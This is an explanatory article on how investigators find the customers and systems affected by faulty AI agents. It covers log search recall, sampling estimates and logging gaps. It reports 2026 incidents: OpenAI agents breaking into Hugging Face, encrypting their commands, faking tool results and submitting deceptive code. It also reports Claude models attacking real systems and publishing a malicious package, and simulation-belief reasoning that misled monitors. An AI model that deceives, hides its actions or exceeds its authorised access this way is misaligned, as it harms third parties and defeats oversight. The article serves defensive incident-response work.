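Business identifiers often appear in systems that trace identifiers don't reach. The order number is in the retailer's database, on the warehouse's packing list and in the courier's records, because people at all three need it for their work. When the error is a wrong address, investigators can also search for the address itself. Searching the courier's records for Alan's address would find Anna's parcel even if every trace had ended at the account database, but it would also find any parcels that Alan ordered himself.

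Companies can connect their investigations by matching details that each has found, even without a shared trace identifier, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was investigating suspicious activity by its own agents, while Hugging Face was investigating an attack by somebody it had not identified. OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

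OpenAI's report also describes a trail that broke at shared storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in an internal software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone on the network could read those parts of the store without logging in. The earlier agents didn't have to send the later ones anything, so a search that followed only messages and requests would have missed the connection. A log of anonymous reads, if one existed, might show that somebody opened the files, but not who.

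Breaks caused by summaries are the hardest to repair. Suppose the fraud-checking agent writes a weekly report stating that 12% of customers with refunds share an address with another customer. A manager reads it and tightens the refund rules. The report doesn't mention Anna or Alan, but their accounts contributed to the figure, and the stricter rules now apply to every customer. The retailer can't trace each refusal back to individual wrong addresses, but it can correct the addresses in a copy of the data and recalculate the figure. If it falls from 12% to 11.8%, the manager would probably have made the same decision. If it falls to 4%, the customers the retailer refused under the new rules belong in the candidate set.

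### Delivery is not use

The sender of a webhook usually keeps a delivery log, which lists the time, destination and response for each attempt. A success code from the warehouse shows that it received the message, but not what it did next. Many systems send the success code before they process a message, so a later fault could have left the old address in place. Even if the warehouse saved the wrong address, it may have had nothing to send to that customer before the correction arrived. Only a label or a courier's record shows that someone used the address.

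An address may have reached the warehouse even if the log shows a failed delivery. The warehouse may have saved it and then taken too long to reply, or a nightly job may have copied it. Suppose the retailer finds 500 wrong addresses. The delivery log shows 490 successful webhooks and 10 failures, and the warehouse printed 130 labels with wrong addresses. If three of those labels belong to customers whose webhooks failed, the addresses probably reached the warehouse by another route. Investigators need to find that route, because it may lead to other systems too.

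The same distinction matters for two statements that AI companies made in 2026 about their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case the company found by reviewing past test runs. A model had published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. According to the post, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

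Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 15, and what the number means depends on its source. A registry's records show that packages were downloaded, but some downloads may come from services that copy packages without running them. To know that a package ran, investigators need evidence from the machine itself or from something the package did. Such evidence exists for at least one of the 15, a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's code sent the company's login details to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

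If Anthropic counted the systems that contacted the collection point, 15 is a minimum, because a machine that ran the code but blocked outgoing connections would not have contacted it. If Anthropic started from download records, it would have needed further evidence that each machine ran the package. The figure also excludes anything reached from those systems, such as the security company's other systems, which are part of the blast radius even though they never downloaded the package.

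The other statement is about the internal software store in OpenAI's report. Starting on 9 July, agents tried to replace a trusted software image, a packaged copy of a program that other machines fetch and run. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement succeeded but found no evidence that another workload had fetched or run the altered image.

Confirming the replacement takes little more than a look at the store, where the wrong content sits under the trusted name. Establishing whether any machine used the image requires a record of every fetch between its replacement and its removal, and preferably a separate record of what each machine ran. OpenAI doesn't name the logs it checked. If it relied on the store's own log, its finding about use is weaker than it sounds, because agents gained administrator access to the storage service during the same month and might have been able to change its records.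 Logs from the machines that would have run the image would be better evidence, if they covered all those machines for the whole period.

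## How investigators search large logs, and what they miss

Investigators can miss affected cases even when the log covers every action for the whole period. They have to decide which records to search and what counts as a hit, and either decision can exclude an affected case.

Suppose the retailer wants to find every conversation in which the new version of its support agent made a false promise, such as a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Only the messages can show these promises. If the investigators forget the chat window that only staff use, they make an error of scope, because they never search those conversations. If they include that window but search only for the word "refund", they make an error of detection, because they miss a conversation in which the agent wrote "you'll get your money back". A better list of search words would fix the error of detection but not the error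 of scope.

### Recall, precision and two-stage searches

Recall is the share of real cases that a search finds, and precision is the share of its hits that are real cases. A search that returns all 6,000 of the new version's conversations has perfect recall, but its precision is so low that the search saves no work.

When a log is too long to read, investigators usually run a cheap filter over everything and then read carefully what it keeps. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 conversations contain a false promise:

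| Group of conversations | Total | With a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the new version handled | 6,000 | 200 |
| Kept by the filter | 900 | 160 |
| Discarded by the filter | 5,100 | 40 |
| Marked as false promises by the readers | 180 | 144 |

The whole search has a precision of 80% (144 out of 180) and a recall of 72% (144 out of 200). Its recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the readers' recall (0.8 × 0.9). Even perfect readers would have found only 160 cases, because the filter had already discarded the other 40.

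Readers can discard a filter's false alarms, but they never see the cases it misses, so the filter should keep too much rather than too little. Suppose a looser filter keeps 2,000 conversations, including 190 of the 200 false promises. At five minutes each, reading them takes 167 hours instead of 75, and equally careful readers find 171 cases instead of 144.

Too many false alarms can also lower recall, if readers get used to dismissing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It doesn't explain why the reviewers dismissed the flags.

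In a real investigation, nobody would know that the true total was 200. The retailer would see only the 144 confirmed cases, and that list would look the same if the total were 150 or 500.

### Anthropic's searches for runaway tests

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for unreported incidents. It wanted to know whether its model, Claude, had also reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, in which the model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

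Anthropic began the review on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. One involved the malicious package that 15 systems ran. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed those incidents.

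Anthropic's earlier checks were unlikely to find them either. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but afterwards it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. A 1% sample of the runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of six particular runs.

The July search was incomplete too. In September, Anthropic reported that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing its own investigation. When Anthropic scanned the missing transcripts, it found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January. The earliest of the first three incidents was in April.

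Anthropic initially missed the fourth incident, a run from January, because its search did not cover the batch of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic explains that it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the transcripts, because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. Nothing suggests that the run was hard to recognise, since Anthropic found it after scanning the right batch. The omission was discovered because somebody had to list the transcripts again for a different purpose.

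Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, just under 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

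This is much stronger evidence than the July search, but it still depends on both stages. The first scan discarded about 472 million transcripts. If a model had started a script that contacted an outside system without printing that system's address, the transcript might have contained nothing for the scan to match, and Claude would never have reviewed it. The conclusion also covers only incidents at least as serious as the four, so milder ones may have occurred.

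The search found the four known incidents again, which rules out a badly broken search, but four cases are too few to measure recall. A search that finds each case independently with probability $r$ will find all four with probability $r^4$, which is 6% at 50% recall and 41% at 80% recall. These incidents were also easier to find than new ones, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. All four came from tests built by the same partner.

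### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face already knew in July that somebody had broken in, but it had to work out what thousands of actions had achieved. It published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions.

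Investigators found the 17,613 actions in the attackers' own logs. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had taken over a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs, on another company's infrastructure and used it as their base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. Investigators mapped the entries to commands and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs from the machines that process datasets, its programming interface and the container where the agents' code had run. Because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the agents' logs, the agents took at least 17,613 actions and possibly more.

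Much of this material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their commands and data into chunks and encrypted them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed account of the report, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that investigators found after reproducing the encryption key. The missing secrets were already in the logs, so this was purely an error of detection. The true share may be even lower than 25%, because investigators decoded most of the encrypted material but not all of it.

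Ordinary software can hide text from a search much as encryption does, though a business agent is unlikely to encrypt its own traffic. If the retailer's harness compresses long tool results to save space, a text search for Alan Smith's address will miss any of those results that contain it. Investigators can test for this by searching for an address they know is in a long result.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company used language-model agents to go through the full log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real impact from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

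The first models Hugging Face tried were commercial ones that run on their providers' servers. Hugging Face had to send them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

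The retailer's refund logs probably wouldn't trigger such a filter, although the logs of an agent that writes code might. But the retailer may not be allowed to send customers' personal data to an outside provider, so it still has a reason to prepare. SANS, a security training organisation, advises having a tested alternative model ready rather than relying on a procedure for requesting exceptions.

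The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's finding that most of the actions failed and led nowhere, and others were decoys. The evidence of what the successful ones did comes largely from the systems the agents reached:

- The agents had permission to change source code. A review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software still matched its expected fingerprints.
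- The agents read an internal database. Network logs ruled out bulk copying, and the database's own audit log showed no writes from the compromised machines at any time during the attack, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, a post by a security vendor.
- The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seem to have contained material related to the test they were trying to cheat on.

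For the retailer, this means that when a model flags a refund, investigators check it against the payment log. SANS also tells defenders to prepare for "hallucinated artifacts at scale". If the support agent mentions an order number in a message, investigators should check that the order exists before adding its supposed owner to the candidate set.

An outside group later provided an unplanned check on Hugging Face's work. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that researchers had decoded from a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face knew that the agents used such services but did not know about this list of links. It told the researchers that the contents duplicated material it already had. If so, its search had missed this list but not the material in it. The check is incomplete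 because the researchers had not decoded everything they collected.

### Language models as log readers

AI models can complete searches that people could not finish. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days in total to study how the agents had behaved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without these agents.

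The same report lists mistakes the analysis agents made. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Some errors were harder to spot because the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A second model can therefore repeat the first one's mistake, especially if both are copies of the same model.

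Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also noted that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data. If a model finds no other cases, investigators need to know which records it read.

A model also tends to find only what its instructions describe. METR ran twelve searches over the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked the results of some of their tool calls. The researchers discovered this in follow-up work, added a search for tampering and eventually identified at least 96 cases. Similarly, if the retailer asks a model to find wrong refunds, the retailer should not expect it to report wrong addresses.

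Anthropic found another weakness when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions would have caught all the incidents tested except the one with the malicious package. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitors to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

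Anthropic's investigators had made a similar mistake. In July they concluded from the models' reasoning that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic showed individual tool results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without anything that came before. These copies were much more likely than the original instance to conclude that they were looking at a real system. This is a reason to have a log reader judge the actions and results before it sees any of the agent's reasoning, although the experiment did not test monitors directly.

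Suppose the retailer's support agent writes "this customer qualifies for double compensation" and refunds £80 on a £40 order. A model that reviews the whole transcript may approve the refund because of this plausible explanation. Showing the model only the order, the refund and the refund policy avoids this risk. When a model searches the messages, it should quote the exact words behind each hit, so that a simple program can confirm that they appear in the log.

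### Planted cases

Investigators can measure recall by adding cases they already know about to the log and counting how many the search finds. The retailer could take 50 conversations with a confirmed false promise and mix them into the log under new run numbers. If the search finds 45, its measured recall is 90%. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

The retailer has to add the planted cases before the filter runs. If it adds them to the 900 conversations the filter has already kept, it will measure only how well the readers find cases, and the search in the table will appear to have 90% recall when it has 72%. The people who choose the search words should not see the planted cases beforehand, or they will choose words that match them.

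Planted cases can still make a search look better than it is, because they resemble the cases that investigators already know how to recognise. If the retailer takes all 50 from customer complaints, the test won't show whether the search can find false promises that customers believed. Writing some new cases in different words helps, as does including other languages if customers use them.

### Samples of what the filter discarded

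A random sample of the discarded records can reveal kinds of cases that nobody thought to plant. In the retailer's example, the filter discarded 5,100 conversations, 40 of which contain a false promise. If people read 300 of these at random, which takes 25 hours, they should expect to find two or three of the 40.

Suppose they find two cases. Scaled up, that suggests about 34 among all 5,100, although the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 120. The wording of the two cases may be more useful than the estimate. If the agent wrote "money back" in both, the investigators can add that phrase to the filter and run it again over all 6,000 conversations. They should then draw a new sample, because they used the old one to change the filter.

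Finding none would be weak evidence, as with the replays, because a sample of 300 has about a 9% chance of missing all 40. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of $n$ records contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. For 300 records this is 1%, or about 50 of the 5,100 discarded conversations.

Random samples work for faults that are fairly common, as many faults in business agents will be. They are almost useless for incidents as rare as Anthropic's. If somebody read a random million of the 472 million discarded transcripts and found no incidents, the rest could still contain about 1,400. Planted examples are more informative for very rare cases.

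### Checking the scope from another record

Neither method can show investigators that they forgot to search a log. To find the omission, they need to compare what they searched with an independent record, as when the payment log revealed refunds missing from the harness log.

METR checked how much of the agents' activity a transcript search at OpenAI had captured. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and METR had a copy of the board and transcripts of some of the agents. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as the vulnerabilities the agents used and mentions of Hugging Face's systems. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI later traced six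 of the fifteen, and a larger check indicated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any transcript from the relevant tests and dates that mentioned the message board's location. This gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, including the earlier ones. When METR repeated the check with 100 new messages, it found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and the probable author of six more. It concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of some transcripts were missing.

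The larger set of transcripts changed the findings as well as the numbers. Greenblatt writes that the team learned about the faked tool results, and understood how the agents had divided up their work, only after it had these transcripts.

The first selection relied on what investigators already knew about the attack, while the second relied on something every agent on the board had to do. The retailer should likewise select runs by version and by the tools they called, and use search words only within that set. To check whether the set is complete, it could randomly draw 100 refunds known to have been issued by the new version from the payment log, and look in the set for the run behind each one. If seven runs are missing and all seven came from the staff chat window, the retailer left that window's log out of its search.

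## What can and cannot be concluded from incomplete logs

Investigators who forget to search the log of the staff chat window can still search it later. But if the harness never logged those conversations, or the retailer has since deleted the log, investigators have to work out what they can conclude from the remaining records. That depends on why the other records are missing.

### Six kinds of log gap

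| Gap | Example | What investigators can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Never emitted | The harness has no code for logging the weekly credits that a scheduler issues | Nothing from this log, for any period |
| Dropped | The log server is down from 09:00 to 11:00 on Tuesday | When the gap occurred, if the number of entries visibly falls |
| Sampled | The harness keeps one trace in five | Roughly how many runs were faulty, and which of the kept ones were |
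| Truncated | The log cuts off a search result after ten of its 25 rows | That the agent searched, and ten of the people it found |
| Expired | The retailer deletes traces after 30 days | Whatever other systems recorded and kept for longer |
| Unattributable | The payment log names only an account that both versions share | That a refund happened, but not which version issued it |

Estimates from incomplete logs are less reliable when the missing entries are related to the fault. A harness that keeps one trace in five at random keeps faulty and sound runs in the same proportion, so the kept traces are a fair guide to the rest. A log server that drops entries when overloaded may lose more entries from faulty runs. If the faulty runs retry a refund several times, for example, they produce the most entries and are the most likely to lose some, so the surviving log will make the new version look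 better than it was.

Investigators also have to notice that entries are missing. A two-hour outage causes a dip in the number of entries, but an event that the software never logs causes no dip, because its count was always zero. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need markers for the start and end of each stage of a run, so that a start without an end reveals lost entries. These markers do not help if the harness has no code for logging a stage.

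A more direct check is to perform a known action and see whether it appears in the log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the audit log. Four kinds of event listed in Microsoft's documentation were missing, including changes to the agent's login requirement and to the service that stores its conversations. Somebody could therefore have given anonymous users access to an agent and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change.

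Microsoft fixed the problem, and all four events appeared when Datadog retested in October. In November two of them were missing again, and they were still unreliable when Datadog published its account in March 2026. By then, Microsoft had said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A team should therefore repeat such tests regularly, because after an incident it can no longer test how the logging was working at the time.

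### OpenAI's missing audit events

OpenAI keeps an audit log of administrative changes that customers make on its API Platform, the service that connects their software to its models. A company would check this log to find out whether a faulty agent, or anyone else, created a new access key. In an incident report on its status page, OpenAI (2026) says the log lost events for about three months.

In November 2025, OpenAI engineers split one large service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked the correct value for a setting it needed to publish audit events. It still carried out customers' requests but dropped the events that should have recorded them. The failed writes left traces in OpenAI's internal logs, but an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring. OpenAI also had no alert for a drop in the number of audit events.

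OpenAI learned of the problem from customers. It opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04 that stopped the loss of events. Recovering the events already lost was much harder.

The gap covered 18 kinds of event, including the creation and deletion of access keys, projects and users. To rebuild the missing records, engineers needed a history of changes to the underlying database. The team at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, confirmed that detailed change logs were unavailable, and OpenAI's own system for copying database changes had not stored all of them. From 22 February, engineers rebuilt what they could from the remaining data.

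They could not recover details of who had made each change, including the user or key responsible, the network address and the browser. For six kinds of update, to things such as keys, projects and users, they could recover only the latest update to each item. If somebody widened a key's permissions on 10 December and narrowed them again on 10 January, the rebuilt log would show the January change without a name, and nothing would show that the key had had wider permissions for a month. The rebuilt log is better than one with the events missing, but a customer who reads it as if it were the original could easily reach a wrong conclusion.

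OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. Counting by type matters because a total can hide the loss of a rare event. If key deletions make up 1% of all entries, losing all of them lowers the total by only 1%. The company is also adding a record in the database itself of who made each change, as a second source. For the period already lost, it suggested that customers check their own identity and change-management logs.

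### Microsoft's gaps in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's internal programs for uploading log data left several of its cloud services with incomplete logs. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* traces the fault to a botched fix for another problem in log collection. Microsoft's notice, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, gave the affected period as 2 to 19 September. Engineers detected the problem on 5 September and limited it by periodically restarting the programs.

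The dates differed by service. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists incomplete sign-in logs for Entra, Microsoft's login service, from 5 September to 3 October. An investigator who relied on the earlier end date would have treated the sign-in log for 25 September as complete. The log would also have looked complete, because only some entries were missing and every day probably still had others.

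Microsoft said it had informed all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two who had lost data and had not been told. Mitiga, which sells log storage, advises customers to check for changes in the volume of logs they received, whether or not they were notified.

Comparing two records may not reveal missing entries if both depend on the same logs. Mitiga's list includes Azure Trusted Signing, which adds digital signatures to software. The service lost signing logs between 8 and 27 September, and Microsoft underbilled customers as a result. The bills evidently depended on those logs, so a customer who checked its signing log against its bill would have found that the two agreed, although both were wrong.

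The second Microsoft case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's files. The audit log is supposed to show which files Copilot used, but in July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that the log sometimes omitted them. He was testing another product when he found the gap, and he argues in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that it could arise by chance as well as on purpose. Another researcher had disclosed the flaw a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by mid-August, but told Korman it had no plans to notify customers.

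*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a fault that left file names out of Copilot's audit records, so the log could contain an entry for an interaction without identifying the document. It reports that the log named the files when tested after the fix. For the period before the fix, a company can't assume that Copilot opened no file just because the entry lists none. Microsoft also keeps compliance copies of these interactions in users' mailboxes. If a copy contains Copilot's full answer, somebody who knows the company's documents may recognise which one it summarised.

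### Estimating the number of faulty runs from a sample

Suppose the retailer's harness kept 20% of its traces, chosen at random, so investigators have 1,200 of the new version's 6,000 runs. They compare the refunds in these traces with the orders and find 36 runs with a wrong refund. If $x$ is the number of faulty runs in the sample and $s$ is the share of traces kept, the estimated total and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it, are

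$$\hat{N} = \frac{x}{s} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{x(1-s)}}{s}$$

This gives an estimate of 36 / 0.2 = 180 faulty runs, with a standard error of about 27. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 130 to 230. The retailer can use these figures to decide how many people to assign to the problem or whether to tell its insurer. It can't use them to work out which customers to write to, because only 36 of the faulty runs have traces and the rest are somewhere among the 4,800 runs without one.

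Multiplying by five works only if every run had the same chance of being in the sample. Some harnesses select traces after each run ends and keep every one with an error. Suppose 400 of the 6,000 runs raised an error and the harness kept all of them, plus 800 of the other 5,600 (one in seven), for the same total of 1,200 traces. If 8 of the 36 faulty runs in the sample raised an error and 28 did not, the estimate is 8 + 28 × 7 = 204 faulty runs, not 36 × 5 = 180. Investigators should therefore ask for the sampling rule that was in force at the time before they calculate anything.

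### Complaints as a second list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the lake's fish was in the first catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of faulty runs from two lists of them.

Suppose 45 customers complain, investigators confirm that each of them received a wrong refund, and 9 of the 45 cases are already among the 36 from the traces. With $n_1$ cases on one list, $n_2$ on the other and $m$ on both, the estimate is

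$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{36 \times 45}{9} = 180$$

The two lists together contain 72 cases (36 + 45 − 9), so about 108 of the estimated 180 are on neither list. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, which could easily have been 6 or 12 by chance instead of 9. The estimated total would then have been 270 or 135.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. If the harness kept more traces of long conversations, and customers complain more after long conversations, the same cases will tend to appear on both lists. With an overlap of 15, the estimate would be 108, which is too low. If the traces come mostly from the retailer's app and the complaints mostly from website users, fewer cases will tend to appear on both lists. With an overlap of 5, the estimate would be 324, which is too high. The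 estimate will also be too high if investigators fail to match a complaint with a trace of the same run.

In most incidents the lists probably overlap too much, because a large or obvious error is more likely to end up on every list. When they do, investigators should treat the estimate as closer to a minimum. They should also leave out complaints that arrived after the retailer wrote to the customers in the traces, since those letters may have prompted the complaints.

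Complaints alone are a biased list, because a customer who receives £80 instead of £40 has little reason to write in. This doesn't bias the estimate if the traces are a random sample, since the sample then contains overpaid and underpaid customers in the right proportion. But capture-recapture adds little in that case. The retailer already knew that it had kept 20% of its traces, and finding 9 of the 45 complaints among them only confirms that figure. The agreement between the two estimates of 180 is a check on the sampling, not separate evidence about the number of faulty runs. Capture-recapture is more useful when a server has dropped traces and nobody knows how many are left.

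### Is the rest guesswork?

Neither estimate identifies the missing customers, and some practitioners conclude that without complete logs a company can only guess. In The First 72 Hours' *Forensic Debt*, a former incident responder writes that when nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, the most confident-sounding account takes the place of the evidence, and executives then rely on it when they decide what to tell regulators and customers. Applied to repairing the damage, the argument has three premises:

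1. A remedy needs a named case.
2. Only the log names it.
3. The lost log cannot be rebuilt.

If all three are true, whatever the retailer does for the customers in the other 144 runs is a guess.

Premise 2 is false for refunds because the payment system recorded every one, including those from runs without a trace. Even *Forensic Debt* concedes that ordinary logs, kept for other purposes, are often all that investigators will have, and recommends keeping them. But such records vary in usefulness. For the missing Copilot Studio events, Datadog Security Labs suggest searching sign-in logs, which show who used the tool during the period but not which settings they changed. This narrows the candidate set but doesn't confirm any of the candidates.

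Premise 3 is partly true. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can add a field afterwards if no system captured it, and OpenAI's engineers could not recover who had made each change. But investigators may not need the old log if they can recompute what each record should contain. For example, a retailer can check a refund without any trace of the conversation by calculating the correct amount from the order, the courier's delivery record and the refund policy, and comparing it with the amount paid.

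Suppose the 4,800 runs without a trace issued 2,400 refunds, no more than one each, and the retailer uses its rollout rule to pick them out. Of these refunds, 2,050 match the calculation and 110 are plainly wrong. The other 240 are smaller than the policy suggests, but a supervisor may have agreed the amount with the customer, and the payment log doesn't include approvals. The retailer has now identified 110 of the estimated 144 missing cases. The sampling estimate doesn't identify individual customers, but it implies that about 34 cases remain, or anywhere from none to about 85 given the range around the estimate.

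Recomputing does not work for reads that no system logged. It also fails for wrong addresses and false promises if the retailer has lost the messages, though a customer may have kept a copy. For these actions, premises 2 and 3 may both be true. The 20% sample causes little trouble for refunds, but here it leaves most of the affected people unidentified.

### Treating every candidate as affected

Premise 1 fails if the retailer can offer the remedy to everyone in the candidate set. Whether it should depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is affected, $M$ the cost of missing an affected case and $F$ the cost of correcting a sound one. Correcting every candidate is worthwhile when

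$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

For the 240 doubtful refunds, $p$ is about 34 / 240, or 14%. Suppose topping up a sound refund wastes £20, while leaving a short one uncorrected costs £60, including the dispute that follows. Topping up without checking is then worthwhile only if $p$ is above 25%, so the retailer should not do it for all 240. It would waste about £4,100 on sound refunds to avoid about £2,000 in losses from short ones. Asking all 240 customers whether they had agreed to the lower amount would cost only £240, at £1 a message. The cases of customers who don't reply would remain open.

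The threshold can be much lower. If a faulty agent may have entered wrong doses in prescriptions, phoning a patient costs perhaps £20, while a missed error could easily cost £100,000. Phoning every patient who might be affected is then worthwhile even if only one in 5,000 is.

Correcting every run that left no trace can do damage of its own. Suppose 1,000 of those runs changed a delivery address, and one change in ten was wrong. Restoring all 1,000 addresses from Monday's backup would fix 100 of them and break the other 900. Asking customers to confirm their address before the next parcel leaves avoids this with little effort. Reclaiming refunds from everyone who might have been overpaid would be a similar mistake, because the retailer would be taking money from people who were entitled to it.

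Offering a remedy to everyone who might have been affected avoids guessing who was, but the list of candidates must be complete. If the retailer had lost its rollout rule and payment log as well as the traces, the candidates would be all the customers who had contacted it during the 72 hours, and perhaps everyone with an account.

### What "we found no evidence" is worth

A company might have searched its OpenAI audit log in January 2026 for access keys that its staff had not authorised. If the faulty service handled its key requests, the search would have found no new keys, even if somebody had created a hundred. The company could truthfully have reported that it had found no evidence of unauthorised keys, but the report would have been worthless as evidence that none had been created.

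The strength of such a statement depends on coverage, the chance $c$ that the log would have revealed a given faulty run. As with the replays, if the gaps are random, the chance of finding none of $k$ faulty runs is $(1-c)^k$. If the log holds 20% of traces and there were 10 faulty runs, this chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of faulty runs for which the chance of finding none is below 5%.

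| Coverage | Chance of finding nothing if 10 runs were faulty | What a clean result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Nothing |
| 5% | 60% | 59 or more faulty runs |
| 20% | 11% | 14 or more |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 or more |
| 90% | Practically zero | 2 or more |

Coverage has to be measured for the fault in question. In the Copilot case, the log could have an entry for every interaction and still not show who had read a particular file. Search errors lower coverage further. If investigators have 20% of the traces and their search finds 72% of the cases in them, $c$ is about 14%.

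The formula also fails when the gaps are not random. If the log server was down for two of the 72 hours, the log covers 97% of the period. But if the fault occurred only during those two hours, perhaps because the same overload caused both the fault and the outage, the log would contain none of the faulty runs. Investigators should check whether anything else unusual happened during a gap before treating it as minor.

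An average can mislead about an individual customer. About 3% of the new version's runs were faulty. The retailer can clear a customer's refund if it has the trace of the run and the refund in it was correct. If it has no trace of another customer's run and has not recomputed the refund, the chance that this run was faulty is still about 3%, as it was before the search. The retailer could write to both customers that it had found no evidence of an error, but only the first should be reassured. It would be more honest to tell the second that the record is missing and ask them to check the amount.

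A public statement such as "We found no evidence of wrong refunds" is hard to assess. It would be more useful for the retailer to report that it had compared every refund from the 72 hours with the corresponding order, and that it could not tell whether 240 of them were correct because it had no record of approvals. A reader could then tell which errors the search might have missed.

### How long companies must keep logs, and how long they may

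Logs also disappear because companies delete them on a schedule. According to Mitiga, companies with a central system for searching security logs typically keep no more than 30 to 90 days of logs there, because of cost and performance. This limits the usefulness of OpenAI's advice to consult other logs. The gap in OpenAI's logs began in November and customers reported it in February, so a company that kept its own logs for 30 days could fill in only the last month.

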